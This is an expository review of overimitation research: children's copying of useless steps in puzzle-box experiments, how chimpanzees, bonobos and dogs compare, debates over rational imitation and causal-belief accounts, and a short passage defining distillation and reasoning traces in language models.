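# Overimitation and practices copied without their reasons

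## What it means to copy a step without knowing its purpose

Overimitation is copying actions that the copier could tell are unnecessary for the goal. Psychologists study it mostly in children between three and five, using boxes with a small prize inside. It is one case of a much wider pattern in which people learn practices, from working a latch to preparing food, by copying others without knowing what each step is for.

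*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes the standard case. A child of three or four sits beside an adult in front of a transparent plastic box. The adult pushes aside a bolt on top of the box and pokes a stick into the hole underneath, where a barrier stops it. Then the adult opens a small door at the front, slides the stick into a tube and pulls out a sticker with the Velcro on the stick's tip. After three demonstrations, the adult tells the child to do whatever seems necessary to get the sticker, and leaves the room. The child removes the bolt and pokes the stick into the top hole before turning to the door.

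The tube that holds the sticker is black even in the transparent box, so the child cannot see the sticker but can see that a stick in the top hole never reaches the tube.

Imitation here means copying the form of another's actions, such as poking the same stick into the same holes in the same order. Emulation means reproducing the result by whatever means the observer chooses, so a child who went straight to the front door would be emulating. Horner and Whiten point out that an emulator has to work out how the steps in the task cause the result, whereas an imitator only has to copy the actions closely enough for the result to follow. The poke into the top hole is an irrelevant action, a demonstrated step that does nothing towards the goal of the sequence. Calling it irrelevant assumes that the goal is to get the sticker, and the experimenters chose that goal, not the child.

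### Hidden causes and visibly absent ones

Horner and Whiten also built a second box, identical but with opaque walls. The adult gave the same demonstration, but the child could not see the barrier, so for all the child knew, the stick in the top hole released a catch.

Copying the poke is then ordinary learning under uncertainty. Suppose a learner loses *L* by leaving out a needed step, performing the step takes effort *c*, and the learner believes the step is needed with probability *p*. Copying is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the sticker is worth a minute of effort to the child and the poke takes two seconds, any probability above one in thirty is enough. With the transparent box, *p* falls close to zero, so the poke is no longer worth the effort, at least if the sticker is all the child wants.

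*'Over-imitation'* (2019), by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, is the most thorough review of the field and bases its definition on this difference. It defines overimitation as copying "perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of a sequence that someone demonstrates. Copying on the opaque box falls outside this definition. The review classes it as learning what an object does and considers it a rational strategy when the mechanism is hidden. A clear case of overimitation is copying the use of a tool that visibly has no physical connection to its target.

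"Perceivably" refers to what the observer can see. A child who overimitates may know that the poke is useless, or may have seen the barrier and still concluded that the poke helps. The definition covers both children, so researchers could agree on it while disagreeing about what the child is thinking.

Many human practices resemble the opaque box. A practice is causally opaque when its users cannot tell, by looking or by ordinary trial, which steps produce the result and how. For example, bitter cassava is a root that can release cyanide, and a cook who learns to make it safe to eat cannot see the poison being removed. Some steps in the recipe may be essential and others pointless, and the cook has no easy way to tell which. Leaving out a step to test it is risky because *L* is now illness rather than a lost sticker, so even a very small *p* justifies the work. Someone who follows the whole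 recipe is imitating, but not overimitating in the strict sense, even if a chemist could later show that one of the steps did nothing. Evidence that children copy visibly useless pokes is therefore not, by itself, evidence about why cooks follow recipes, nor does the success of a recipe explain why children copy the pokes.

The two situations are easy to confuse, and the review itself comes close to doing so. Hoehl and colleagues open with the cargo cults of Melanesia as a real-life example of overzealous imitation. Members built wooden aeroplanes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, by their own account in the hope that their ancestors would send them goods like those of the Europeans. But they could not see how the goods were made or shipped, so they could not tell whether the drills were connected to the cargo. By the review's own definition, the case belongs with the opaque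 box.

Hoehl and colleagues concede that children in the laboratory may also find it hard to tell whether a step on an unfamiliar device is necessary, even when transparent walls reduce the uncertainty. Removing a bolt from the outside of a container does not look as though it could affect a prize inside, but children are familiar with remote controls, which act on things without touching them.

Some researchers use "overimitation" more loosely than the definition allows, applying it to tasks in which participants cannot infer that a step is irrelevant. A reported rate of overimitation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the participants could see. The term "faithful imitation" also varies in meaning. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, treat it as another name for overimitation, while Hoehl and colleagues use it as a broader term that also covers other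 kinds of close copying.

### Odd methods that work

In another well-known group of experiments, infants watch an adult bend down and switch on a touch-sensitive lamp with her forehead, and then copy her. Using a hand would be easier, but the head touch is not an irrelevant action, because it does light the lamp. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois therefore set such tasks aside, because they involve unusual means and so do not measure overimitation as such. The two behaviours are defined differently but may still share causes. Hoehl and colleagues cite Yu and Kushnir's finding that children's copying of irrelevant actions correlates with their copying of inefficient methods.

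In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult turning on a lamp by touching it with her head. In one version her hands were free. In the other she was holding a blanket closed around herself with both hands, as if cold. Infants copied the head touch much more often when her hands were free. The researchers took this as evidence of "rational imitation". On their account, an infant who sees the adult leave her free hands unused infers that using the head must have some advantage. When her hands are occupied, the infant can see why she used her head and, having free hands, has no reason to copy her. If this is right, 14-month-olds already consider why a person chose a method before they adopt it.

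Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reproduced the result but rejected the explanation. In their experiment, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. They suspected that the eye-catching blanket had drawn the infants' attention away from her head. So in a third condition, to get the infants used to the blanket before the demonstration, the adult also wore it during a five-minute warm-up, with her hands occupied, and kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. This made her reason for not using her hands clearer, so if the rational account were right, copying should have stayed low or dropped further, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch.

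A fourth condition did the reverse, combining free hands with a distraction, two bright red smiley faces on the table. In this condition 8 of 15 infants copied, which falls between the two original figures and does not differ significantly from either. The case against rational imitation therefore rests mainly on the warm-up condition, and on groups of about fifteen infants.

Posture is another rival explanation. Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering (Bekkering also co-authored the 2002 experiment) pointed out that an infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with the head needs both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, so infants could adopt her posture. According to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, which summarises their experiment, infants copied most often in the two conditions where the adult's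 hands rested on the table, including one in which she held a ball in each hand. That fits the posture explanation, but the warm-up condition of Beisert and colleagues does not, because infants copied the adult even though her hands were under a blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argued that the results of Paulus and his colleagues have other possible explanations.

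Infants copy the head touch selectively, but it is unsettled whether they do so by weighing the adult's reasons. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) ask why older children and adults reproduce steps that accomplish nothing when even infants imitate selectively and rationally. If the infants were only distracted, part of this puzzle disappears, because there would be no early habit of checking reasons that older children later gave up.

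### Accidents

Children do not copy every movement they see an adult make. In an experiment by Want and Harris, which Horner and Whiten discuss, the demonstrator said "Oops" after an accidental and irrelevant action, and three-year-olds left that action out of their own attempts. Horner and Whiten note a second difference from their own experiment, in which children saw three demonstrations before first touching the box instead of one. An action that an adult repeats three times looks deliberate. According to Hoehl and colleagues, later experiments that marked irrelevant actions as unintentional had similar results. Their definition of an action as deliberate, goal-directed behaviour excludes accidental movements.

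Children select which actions to copy by whether the adult meant to do them, even when they do not select by whether the actions work, so they are not simply copying everything they see. Selecting by intention is sensible because most of what people deliberately do to an object serves some purpose. It fails mainly when someone performs a useless step on purpose.

### The trouble with "over"

Lyons, Young and Keil introduced the word "overimitation" in 2007, two years after the puzzle-box experiment. Gardiner objected in 2014 that the word suggests children add something to what they saw, when they actually copy it very precisely. Gardiner preferred "indiscriminate imitation", and Whiten has used "blanket copying". Neither is obviously better, because both suggest that children copy everything, and children leave out actions done by accident.

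Hoehl and colleagues accept that the word "overimitation" is easy to misread. They use "over" to mean only that someone copies more than is necessary for an assumed goal, such as getting a prize out of a box. It does not mean that the behaviour is harmful or a malfunction in the child's everyday life. They keep the term because scores of papers already use it and researchers communicate more easily when they share one name for the behaviour.

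That defence depends heavily on the assumed goal, which March, Rigby Dames and colleagues question in *The role of context in "overimitation"*. They propose that children often take the movement itself to be the adult's goal, as people do when watching a dance. In their first experiment, 30 children aged two to five watched an adult perform actions in a peculiar style, such as hopping a coin across a table. Sometimes the action had an obvious purpose (the coin went into a box) and sometimes it had none (the coin ended up at an unmarked spot). On a scale from 0 to 2, the children's copying of the style averaged 0.87 when there was an obvious purpose and 1.53 when there was none. In a second experiment, children also copied the style more when the adult reached a goal beyond the movement itself, but by a clearly inefficient route.

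If children see the poke into the top hole this way, it is part of what they are trying to do, and it is unnecessary only for the experimenter's goal. The evidence is indirect, though. A hopping coin does reach its destination, so these tasks test the manner of an effective action and are closer to the lamp than to the useless poke. They show that children's idea of the goal shifts with the setting, which is reason enough to investigate the goal in a puzzle-box experiment rather than assume it.

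### Terms for artificial learners

Artificial systems also learn from records of what others did. A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is and selecting one. Its developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. To train it on demonstrations, they collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers or logs of a completed task, and adjust the numbers to make the model more likely to produce similar text. When another model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation, the model that wrote them is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which is intermediate text that works through the problem or checks a result. A trace can contain steps that contribute nothing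 to the answer, and a student trained on whole traces is trained on those steps too. A demonstration may or may not include the rationale of a step, meaning the reason for it. Applying "overimitation" to a model in the strict sense requires a substitute for seeing the barrier in the box, namely independent evidence that the model was able to tell that the step was unnecessary. For instance, the model might answer correctly when someone asks whether the step is needed.

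## The puzzle-box experiment with children and chimpanzees

Horner and Whiten tested their two boxes on chimpanzees before testing them on children. They wanted to know whether an ape copies more closely when it cannot see how a device works. They expected chimpanzees, and perhaps children too, to drop the useless steps when the walls were transparent. The chimpanzees dropped them, but the children kept poking the stick into the top hole, and that difference prompted the research on overimitation.

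### Twelve chimpanzees and two boxes

The chimpanzees were two to six years old and lived at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda, which houses animals rescued mainly from the bushmeat trade. Each one sat beside the experimenter or on her lap while she went through the same steps the children later saw, first at the useless top hole and then at the front door. The tube held food instead of a sticker, and black plastic around the food kept the animals from seeing or smelling it even when the door was open.

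Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first trial and one more before each of its next two trials. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated this procedure with the other box. Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and six with the clear one.

Horner and Whiten counted how often each animal put the stick into each hole and calculated the share that went into the useless one:

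useless share = top insertions ÷ (top insertions + front insertions)

A share of 50% means the animal pokes both holes equally often, and a share of 75% means it pokes the top hole three times for every poke at the front. The table gives the median shares, including those for the 16 children who later did the same task for a sticker.

| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first (6) | 59% | 6% |
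| Chimpanzees, clear box first (6) | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque box first (8) | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first (8) | 75% | 80% |

Among the chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, useless pokes fell from 59% to 6% when they moved to the clear one. Horner and Whiten compared each animal's two scores with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether rises or falls dominate. Their result (Z = −2.20) is the most extreme that six animals can produce, so all six must have made fewer useless pokes with the clear box.

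Practice, rather than the transparent walls, could explain that drop, since these six had already worked the opaque box three times and might have learned that the front door was enough. But the chimpanzees that began with the clear box had no such practice, and their median was 0%. Horner and Whiten add that the animals included or left out the top hole from their first trial, before they could learn by trying.

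The clear-first chimpanzees then moved to the opaque box, where they could no longer see the barrier. The experimenter again demonstrated the poke into the top hole, but the clear-first group's median rose only to 8%. The other six chimpanzees, who had used the opaque box before seeing inside one, had a median of 59%. Horner and Whiten suggest that the clear-first animals carried over what they had learned about the mechanism. If so, a chimpanzee's copying depends on what it already knows about a device as well as what it can see. A chimpanzee that has watched the stick stop at a barrier has little reason to expect the poke to work in another box of the same shape.

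The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than the evidence for the drop from 59% to 6%. Horner and Whiten found no significant change when the clear-first animals moved to the opaque box (P = 0.11), but their figures imply that three of the six poked the top hole more and the other three did not change. With only three changes, a Wilcoxon test cannot reach significance, however large the changes are. They also report no test of the difference between 8% and 59%, the comparison that matters here.

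Habit is another possible explanation, since the clear-first animals had already got food by going straight to the front and may have kept doing it. Habit cannot fully explain the result, because the opaque-first animals gave up a routine that had also earned them food. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, though, because a short routine that works is easier to keep than a long one.

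### Rakes and barriers

Transparent walls help an animal only if it understands what it sees through them, so Horner and Whiten gave the same 12 chimpanzees two more tests over the following weeks.

In the first test, two rakes lay outside the animal's room with their handles sticking through the bars. Pulling one rake would bring in a piece of food, while pulling the other would miss it. The chimpanzees chose the right rake first in a median of 80% of ten trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and two made no mistakes. In the second test, the animal chose between two rakes, each in front of a box with a visible piece of banana, but a clear plastic panel blocked the way to one of the pieces. The median was 75% correct over eight trials, and three animals made no mistakes.

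These results show that the chimpanzees had some idea that a tool must touch the food to move it, and that a clear panel would stop the tool. Their choices did not improve over the trials in either test, so they probably already had this knowledge. The tests do not prove that they used it at the puzzle box, nor do they show a deep grasp of causes. Horner and Whiten's argument does not require a deep grasp, because a chimpanzee could tell that the top hole was useless from the simple rule that the tool must touch the food.

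Horner and Whiten did not give the children these tests, relying instead on earlier experiments in which three- to five-year-olds correctly predicted which changes to an apparatus would matter. Overimitation in the strict sense requires that the child could tell the poke was unnecessary, and the evidence of that for this box comes from different children who were tested with other devices.

### What the children copied

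The 16 children were 41 to 59 months old and came from two nurseries, in St Andrews and Dundee. Their medians stayed between 71% and 80%. Both groups ended at 80% with their second box, whether it was clear or opaque, which looks more like a slight effect of practice than an effect of transparency. Neither change was significant. With eight children in each group, a modest effect of transparency could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the chimpanzees' fall from 59% to 6% would not have.

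Horner and Whiten also tested how closely each species copied the way an action was done. The bolt could be pushed out from one side or dragged out from the other, and the door could be lifted or slid. Half the participants saw the bolt pushed and the door lifted, and the other half saw the bolt dragged and the door slid. Children who had seen the door lifted had a median of 100% for lifting, and those who had seen it slid had a median of 0%. The medians for pushing the bolt were also 100% and 0%.

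The chimpanzees copied more loosely. Those that had seen the door lifted then lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slid. They showed no sign of copying what was done with the bolt. Most discovered a small gap behind it through which the stick could reach the top hole, and only five ever took the bolt out, so even chimpanzees that poked the useless top hole often did so without removing the bolt first.

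Task difficulty does not seem to explain the children's behaviour. In pilot work, Horner and Whiten removed the bolt and the door, leaving only the two holes, and children still used both. They tentatively suggest that children attend more to what the demonstrator does, and perhaps to what she means to do, than to the result.

### Objections to the comparison

The study tested only twelve chimpanzees and sixteen children, but the gap between them with the clear box is very wide, with medians of 0% and 6% for the chimpanzees and 75% and 80% for the children. The small samples are a greater problem for finer results, such as the carry-over from the clear box to the opaque one.

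The two species also did the task under different social conditions. In the pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, the experimenter therefore gave little instruction and left the room. She also told the children that she would not be able to see them, and a hidden camera recorded what they did. The chimpanzees received no such instructions, and the experimenter did not leave them alone with the box.

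These changes make the result more striking, because they should have reduced copying if an adult's presence puts pressure on children to copy. But a child can still believe that the game is about copying after the adult has gone. After getting the sticker, children typically put the bolt and door back before they called the experimenter, although the instructions mentioned only getting the sticker. A footnote reports, without giving numbers, that pilot children copied whether or not the experimenter was present, with a glove puppet as the demonstrator, and with no verbal instructions. The children may therefore have been playing a copying game that the chimpanzees had no way of knowing about.

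Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition*, found similar copying of unnecessary actions among children in a large industrialised city and in remote Bushman communities in southern Africa. The difference between children and chimpanzees therefore does not seem to come from something peculiar to Scottish nurseries.

The demonstrator was human for both species, so only the children watched a member of their own species. But the chimpanzees apparently copied the same woman when she poked the top hole of the opaque box. If her species explains the result, there must be a reason it mattered only when the walls were transparent.

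That reply assumes the chimpanzees were copying her when they poked the opaque box. Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) doubt this in *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*. Putting sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so a demonstration may only have drawn their attention to the top hole, and they could have poked it without copying the action. No chimpanzee in the 2005 experiment faced a box without a demonstration, so nobody knows how often they would have poked the top hole anyway. Tennie and colleagues accept that the chimpanzees responded to causal information about locations, but not that the experiment shows they can imitate an action.

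The objection weakens one half of the 2005 conclusion, that chimpanzees switch to imitation when they cannot see the mechanism. It affects the clear-box result much less. Unlike the children, the chimpanzees largely left out the pokes into the top hole when they could see the barrier, whatever the explanation for those pokes.

Tennie and colleagues also tested apes without a human demonstrator. They trained some apes to open puzzle boxes in front of others in their group, while human adults demonstrated for children. The observers were 36 apes, most of them chimpanzees, and 74 two-year-olds. Each box could be opened in two ways. On their first attempts, the children used the demonstrated method more often than expected from children and apes who had seen no demonstration. The apes did not, and they showed some copying only when the researchers averaged over several trials. The experiment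 does not test overimitation, because the boxes involved no useless steps, but it shows that apes do not copy closely even when the demonstrator is another ape.

### Orangutans and bonobos

Call and Tomasello (1995), in *Use of social information in the problem solving of orangutans*, had earlier shown 14 orangutans how to work an apparatus with a hidden mechanism. The orangutans showed no sign of imitating either human or orangutan demonstrators. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that apes imitate whenever they cannot see how something works. Horner and Whiten suspect that the lever's movements in that experiment were too small, or too similar to one another, for the apes to copy.

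In 2010 Nielsen and Susianto tested captive orangutans for overimitation and, like Horner and Whiten with chimpanzees, did not find it. Clay and Tennie (2017) ran the largest test with a single ape species. *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* tested 46 bonobos aged 3 to 29 at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 77 children aged 3 to 5 recruited at a science museum in Birmingham. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Clay and Tennie chose them partly because they are more tolerant of one another and more attentive to social cues than chimpanzees, which should make copying more likely.

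A human demonstrator held a small wooden box with a reward inside and made two gestures before opening it. In one version, the demonstrator rubbed the lid with the back of the hand and then rotated a wrist in the air beside the box. In the other, the demonstrator traced a cross on the lid with a finger and then followed the groove around the box. The gestures did not move or change anything. After three demonstrations, the participant received a replica that could not be opened, so that ordinary methods would fail and the participant would be more tempted to copy the gestures.

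The bonobos bit, kicked, pounded and shook the box, but none made any of the gestures. Among the children, 21 of the 27 who saw the first pair of gestures copied at least one, as did 21 of the 26 who saw the second pair. Of the remaining children, five refused to take part, and the other 19 saw no gestures and made none. The children who copied did so before they tried to pry the box open, so they were not using the gestures as a last resort.

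The sample of 46 bonobos could have missed a rare tendency to copy, but probably not a common one. If one bonobo in sixteen were disposed to copy, a sample of that size would contain no copiers only about one time in twenty. The use of a human demonstrator is also unlikely to explain why the bonobos didn't copy. Clay and Tennie cite two experiments in which chimpanzees failed to copy new actions from other chimpanzees. They also cite a review of 23 direct comparisons, in which Boesch concluded that human demonstrators did not seem to influence the differences between chimpanzees and people.

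The bonobos' failure to copy is harder to interpret. Untrained apes rarely copy unfamiliar body movements of any kind, so a bonobo that ignores a rotating wrist may be unable to copy it rather than unwilling to do something useless. The gestures traced with a finger are less open to this objection, because Clay had seen bonobos at the sanctuary make such movements. Clay and Tennie leave open whether the animals were unable, unwilling or both. The 2005 experiment separates these explanations better, because every chimpanzee could put a stick into a hole. The bonobo experiment had a much larger sample, and its actions cannot be mistaken for interest in a particular hole.

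The demonstrator stayed in the room this time, which probably encouraged the children to copy. Clay and Tennie concede this, but note that the demonstrator also stayed with the bonobos, who still copied nothing.

### Dogs

Dogs copy some useless actions, although less clearly than children do. Mackie and Huber (2024) summarise two earlier experiments in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*. In one, by Huber and colleagues, about 49% of dogs touched at least one coloured dot on a wall after a person had done so, although the dots had nothing to do with the food. In the other, by Johnston and colleagues, 59% of dogs were still using an irrelevant lever by their fourth trial.

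Mackie and Huber cite these figures alongside 70–80% for the children in Horner and Whiten's experiment, but the numbers are not comparable. The dog figures are the percentages of dogs that performed a useless action, while the children's figure is the median percentage of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

In their own experiment, Mackie and Huber tested 81 pet dogs to see whether dogs copy a useless step because they think it works. In the demonstration, the dog's owner crouched on all fours, stepped into an open box, pushed the lid off a bucket with their nose, showed the dog the toy ball inside and put it back, then stepped into the box again. Stepping into the box did nothing. Beforehand, 25 of the dogs had learned this by being led into the boxes and getting the ball from the bucket themselves. Another 28 saw the demonstrations without that experience, and the other 28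 saw no demonstrations. Every dog then had four one-minute trials.

Experienced and inexperienced dogs went to the box about equally often, but at different times. Both groups showed interest in it on about 38% of the occasions the researchers scored, compared with 21% for dogs that had seen no demonstration. The inexperienced dogs tended to go to the box before they got the ball, as if it might help, while the experienced dogs tended to go afterwards. Because a dog that already has the ball cannot be going to the box to get it, Mackie and Huber conclude that the experienced dogs had a second, social goal. They note that in earlier experiments dogs copied their own caregiver more than a stranger.

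The evidence that the dogs copied the action is weaker. Mackie and Huber scored the box on a scale from 0 to 4, and a dog earned a point for walking up to it while looking at it. Before getting the ball, inexperienced dogs put all four paws in the box in 7 of 112 trials, barely more than the 5 of 112 for dogs that had seen no demonstration. Most of the difference in scores came from approaching or touching the box, which a dog might do only because its owner had been there.

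In 6 of 100 trials, experienced dogs put at least one paw in the box after getting the ball, which dogs that saw no demonstration never did. So a few dogs may well copy a step they have reason to know is useless, but usually after they have the ball. The children in the 2005 experiment did the useless step first, as the demonstrator had.

### Chimpanzees with grass in their ears

*Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (Van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues, 2025) complicates the contrast between children and chimpanzees. It describes two habits that spread through a group at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. According to Durham University's *Chimpanzees adopt social fads even when they serve no purpose study finds* (2025), five of the eight chimpanzees in the group began to put grass or small sticks in their ears within weeks, and six began to put them in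 their rectums. Of the 136 chimpanzees in seven other groups, only two did either. Both were males in a group where a habit of putting grass in the ear had arisen more than a decade earlier.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues found strong evidence that the habits had spread along social ties. The habits may have started with chimpanzees copying people. Earth.com's *Chimpanzees copy strange useless trends just like humans do* reports that the two groups with ear-grass habits had the same caregivers, who sometimes cleaned their own ears with grass or sticks. It adds that nobody has seen such habits in wild chimpanzees, which have less free time.

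Chimpanzees can therefore pick up behaviour from one another that brings them no food or other obvious material benefit, though in Utrecht University's *A pointless fashion trend?* Van Leeuwen suggests that copying a companion might strengthen a social bond. Putting grass in the ear is not overimitation as psychologists define it, because it is not an extra step on the way to some other goal.

Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, dispute several claimed differences between apes and humans, but regard this one as the most convincing. They know of no evidence that apes copy actions visibly irrelevant to a demonstrated goal. The remaining contrast is between young children and great apes without special training or a human upbringing. When a reward is at stake and a step visibly does nothing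 to obtain it, most children have performed the step, while the apes tested so far have mostly left it out. These results do not show that chimpanzees understand the box better than children do, because Horner and Whiten tested only the chimpanzees' understanding.

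## Whether children believe the extra step is needed

The simplest explanation of the useless poke is that the child thinks it helps. On this view, she both removes the bolt and opens the door because she believes the sticker will not come out otherwise. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed this in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, when other researchers mostly attributed the copying to sociability or habit. If they are right, overimitation is a mistake about how a device works, and a child who makes it may be trying to be efficient.

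### From a deliberate action to a false belief

According to one argument, children grow up around many tools and devices whose workings are hard to see, but adults seldom do something to an object on purpose without a reason. A deliberate action is therefore good evidence that it does something.

Adults also rely on this evidence when they watch someone operate an unfamiliar machine, but often by choice. Lyons and colleagues suggest that children do so automatically, a hypothesis called automatic causal encoding. On this account, a child who sees an adult deliberately act on a new object records the action as necessary for the result, even if she can see that it touches nothing that affects the result. In the earlier rule for when copying is worthwhile, the adult's action keeps *p*, the believed probability that the step is needed, high despite the barrier.

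A child who believes the extra step is needed will keep copying it even when an adult asks her to do nothing unnecessary, because she does not think the step is unnecessary. Lyons and colleagues accept that overimitation should be unavoidable if children hold this belief. They argue that if children copied only to please the adult or out of habit, clear instructions to leave out unnecessary steps should stop them fairly easily.

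Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini made a weaker proposal in 2005, which Wood, Kendal and Flynn call "copy now, refine later" in *Copy me or copy you?* (2013). As a rule of thumb, the child copies the whole sequence, because most of what people do with objects is worth copying, and drops the useless parts later. She can do this with no idea what the poke is for. If she is following this rule, she should be able to leave out a visibly useless step when an adult asks her to, and should copy less as she gets to know the device.

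### Training, warnings and a race

To find out whether children could stop copying useless steps, Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot them. The experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar transparent containers, usually adding a pointless action such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the child which actions were necessary and which were silly. He praised right answers and corrected wrong ones by getting the dinosaur out without the pointless action.

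He then brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out once, using both useful and useless steps. Then he told the child to get it out any way she wanted and left the room. Each child used two of three such objects: the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome.

Another 62 children had the same training but looked for the turtle without a demonstration, and only a small minority of them worked the useless mechanisms. Lyons and colleagues compared the groups by their odds, meaning the number of children who did a useless step divided by the number who did not. The odds were 147 times higher after a demonstration for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 times higher for the Cage and 5.1 times higher for the Dome. All three differences were significant. Odds ratios grow very fast as percentages approach 0 or 100, so 147 does not mean that 147 times as many children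 copied.

Children who did best in the training copied as often as the others. They could tell that using the feather was silly, but they still operated a mechanism that most children who had not been taught left alone.

How these children copied also suggests that they cared about efficiency. The useless step on the Cage was to turn a basket, and some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle close to the axis. Of those who copied the turn, 78% found an easier grip, which a child playing a game of exact copying would not do. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children take each change an adult makes to the object to be necessary, but choose for themselves how to make it. This evidence comes from exceptions, however, since children generally matched the adult's manner 75–94% of the time.

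Another 29 children had the training and then an explicit warning. The experimenter told each child that he might do something silly and extra, as with the feather, and that the child should do only what they had to. He reminded them of this before he left. These children did not copy significantly less than children who had not been warned. But each child used only one of two objects, so there were about fifteen children per object, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

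A child could also have removed the bolt and still obeyed the warning as she understood it. Unlike the feather, which has nothing to do with the jar, the bolt is part of the box, so she may have thought that taking it out is how people open a box like that. She would then not have considered it silly, whether or not she believed it was necessary.

In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (2011), Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues had children race a puppet for a prize, so that performing useless steps put them at a disadvantage. The children kept performing the steps even while they were losing. Whether they copied a step depended on whether the adult seemed to act on purpose, as we would expect if children treat an adult's purpose as evidence about causes.

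### A container in two halves

If children copy a step because they believe it helps cause the result, they should leave out steps they are unlikely to believe could work. Even three-month-old infants react with surprise when objects seem to affect each other without touching. Lyons and colleagues therefore built the Igloo, a container in two halves with a removable connector. The adult performed a useless step on one half and took a toy turtle out of the other. Some of the 29 children saw the halves joined, and the rest saw them separated by a gap.

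The odds of children copying the useless step were 5.3 times higher when the halves were joined than when there was a gap between them (P = 0.04). With the gap, children did not perform the step significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

This result is the most distinctive support for the hypothesis, because a child who copies for fun or for company has no obvious reason to care about a connector. The statistical evidence is weak, though, and the groups were too small to show that copying had disappeared. The gap may also have changed what the child took the task to be. Two separate objects look like two tasks, so a child who wants the turtle from one may not think the other is part of her turn.

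*Why do we imitate nonsense?* (Schleihauf, 2018) describes a similar pattern with another box. The demonstrators added four useless actions. Two involved touching the box (pushing a dead lever and pressing a dead button) and two did not (clapping, and tapping a rod against the palm). Five-year-olds mostly copied the actions that involved touching the box. They may have thought these were more likely to work, or they may have seen them as part of dealing with the box and seen the clapping as something the adult happened to do.

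### When the experiment seems to be over

Lyons and colleagues also tested the first group of children after telling them that the study had finished. An assistant brought the objects back, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter, apparently in a hurry, said he was worried that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles inside, and asked the child to check while he did other things. A child who had copied only because that seemed to be the game now had good reason to skip the unnecessary steps.

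Copying did not change significantly for the Cage or the Dome, although the change for the Dome came close (χ² = 3.3, where 3.84 is the usual threshold). Copying fell sharply for the Puzzle Box. Children who had seen the demonstration still had 6.9 times the odds of working the useless mechanism compared with children who had seen none, down from 147 times in the main experiment.

Lyons and colleagues stress that copying persisted, and that the children had to remember steps they had seen once and had since handled one or two other objects. But copying fell on the Puzzle Box, and a child who believes that the bolt must come out has as much reason to remove it for a busy adult as for an experimenter. Some children may have forgotten the step. If forgetting does not explain the fall, part of the original copying came from the experimental setting. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children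 may copy closely to show the experimenter that they were paying attention.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* reports overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, so the experimental setting cannot explain all of it. A wish to satisfy an experimenter is therefore less likely as a general explanation, but the finding does not show whether these people thought the extra steps worked.

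### Children who already know the short way

A child's false belief about a device should weaken once the child learns how it works. In many experiments, including the original one, an opaque tube hid the prize, so children may have suspected a hidden connection between the useless steps and the prize. Schleihauf and her colleagues used a box with a transparent tube. The only necessary steps were to open a flap and insert a magnetic rod, which pulled out a marble that the child could exchange for stickers.

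Five-year-olds copied the useless actions about as often as they had with an opaque tube. A second adult, who ignored the child, then took out a marble without them. Copying fell slightly, but the children still performed the useless actions more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

Schleihauf takes these results to favour social explanations. But the transparent tube is weak evidence against automatic encoding, because Lyons and colleagues had said from the start that children encode an action as necessary even when they can see evidence that it isn't. It is stronger evidence against the idea that children are merely unsure what the tube conceals. The results after the second demonstration are harder to reconcile with a false belief, because the children had by then seen a marble come out without anyone touching the lever.

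In an earlier experiment with the opaque tube, children switched to the short method if the second adult talked to them, but kept the extra steps if she ignored them. The marble came out without the extra steps in both cases, so a causal account can't explain the difference without an additional factor. For example, an adult who engages with a child may hold the child's attention better or seem a more reliable source.

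The result was different when children learned the short method first. They watched one adult use it, tried it themselves, and then watched another adult add useless actions. They copied those actions no more than children who had seen no demonstration performed them, even when the first adult had ignored the child and the second had engaged with her. That difference should have made the longer method more likely if the children were copying for social reasons. A few children added the extra steps, but most who knew the lever was unnecessary did not use it.

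By the end of both versions, every child had seen that the short method worked, but those who had started with the long one tended to keep it. They may have held on to their first belief, or they may have had no reason to give up a method that had earned them stickers and took only a few seconds longer. The order effect therefore does not show that children who kept using the lever still thought it worked.

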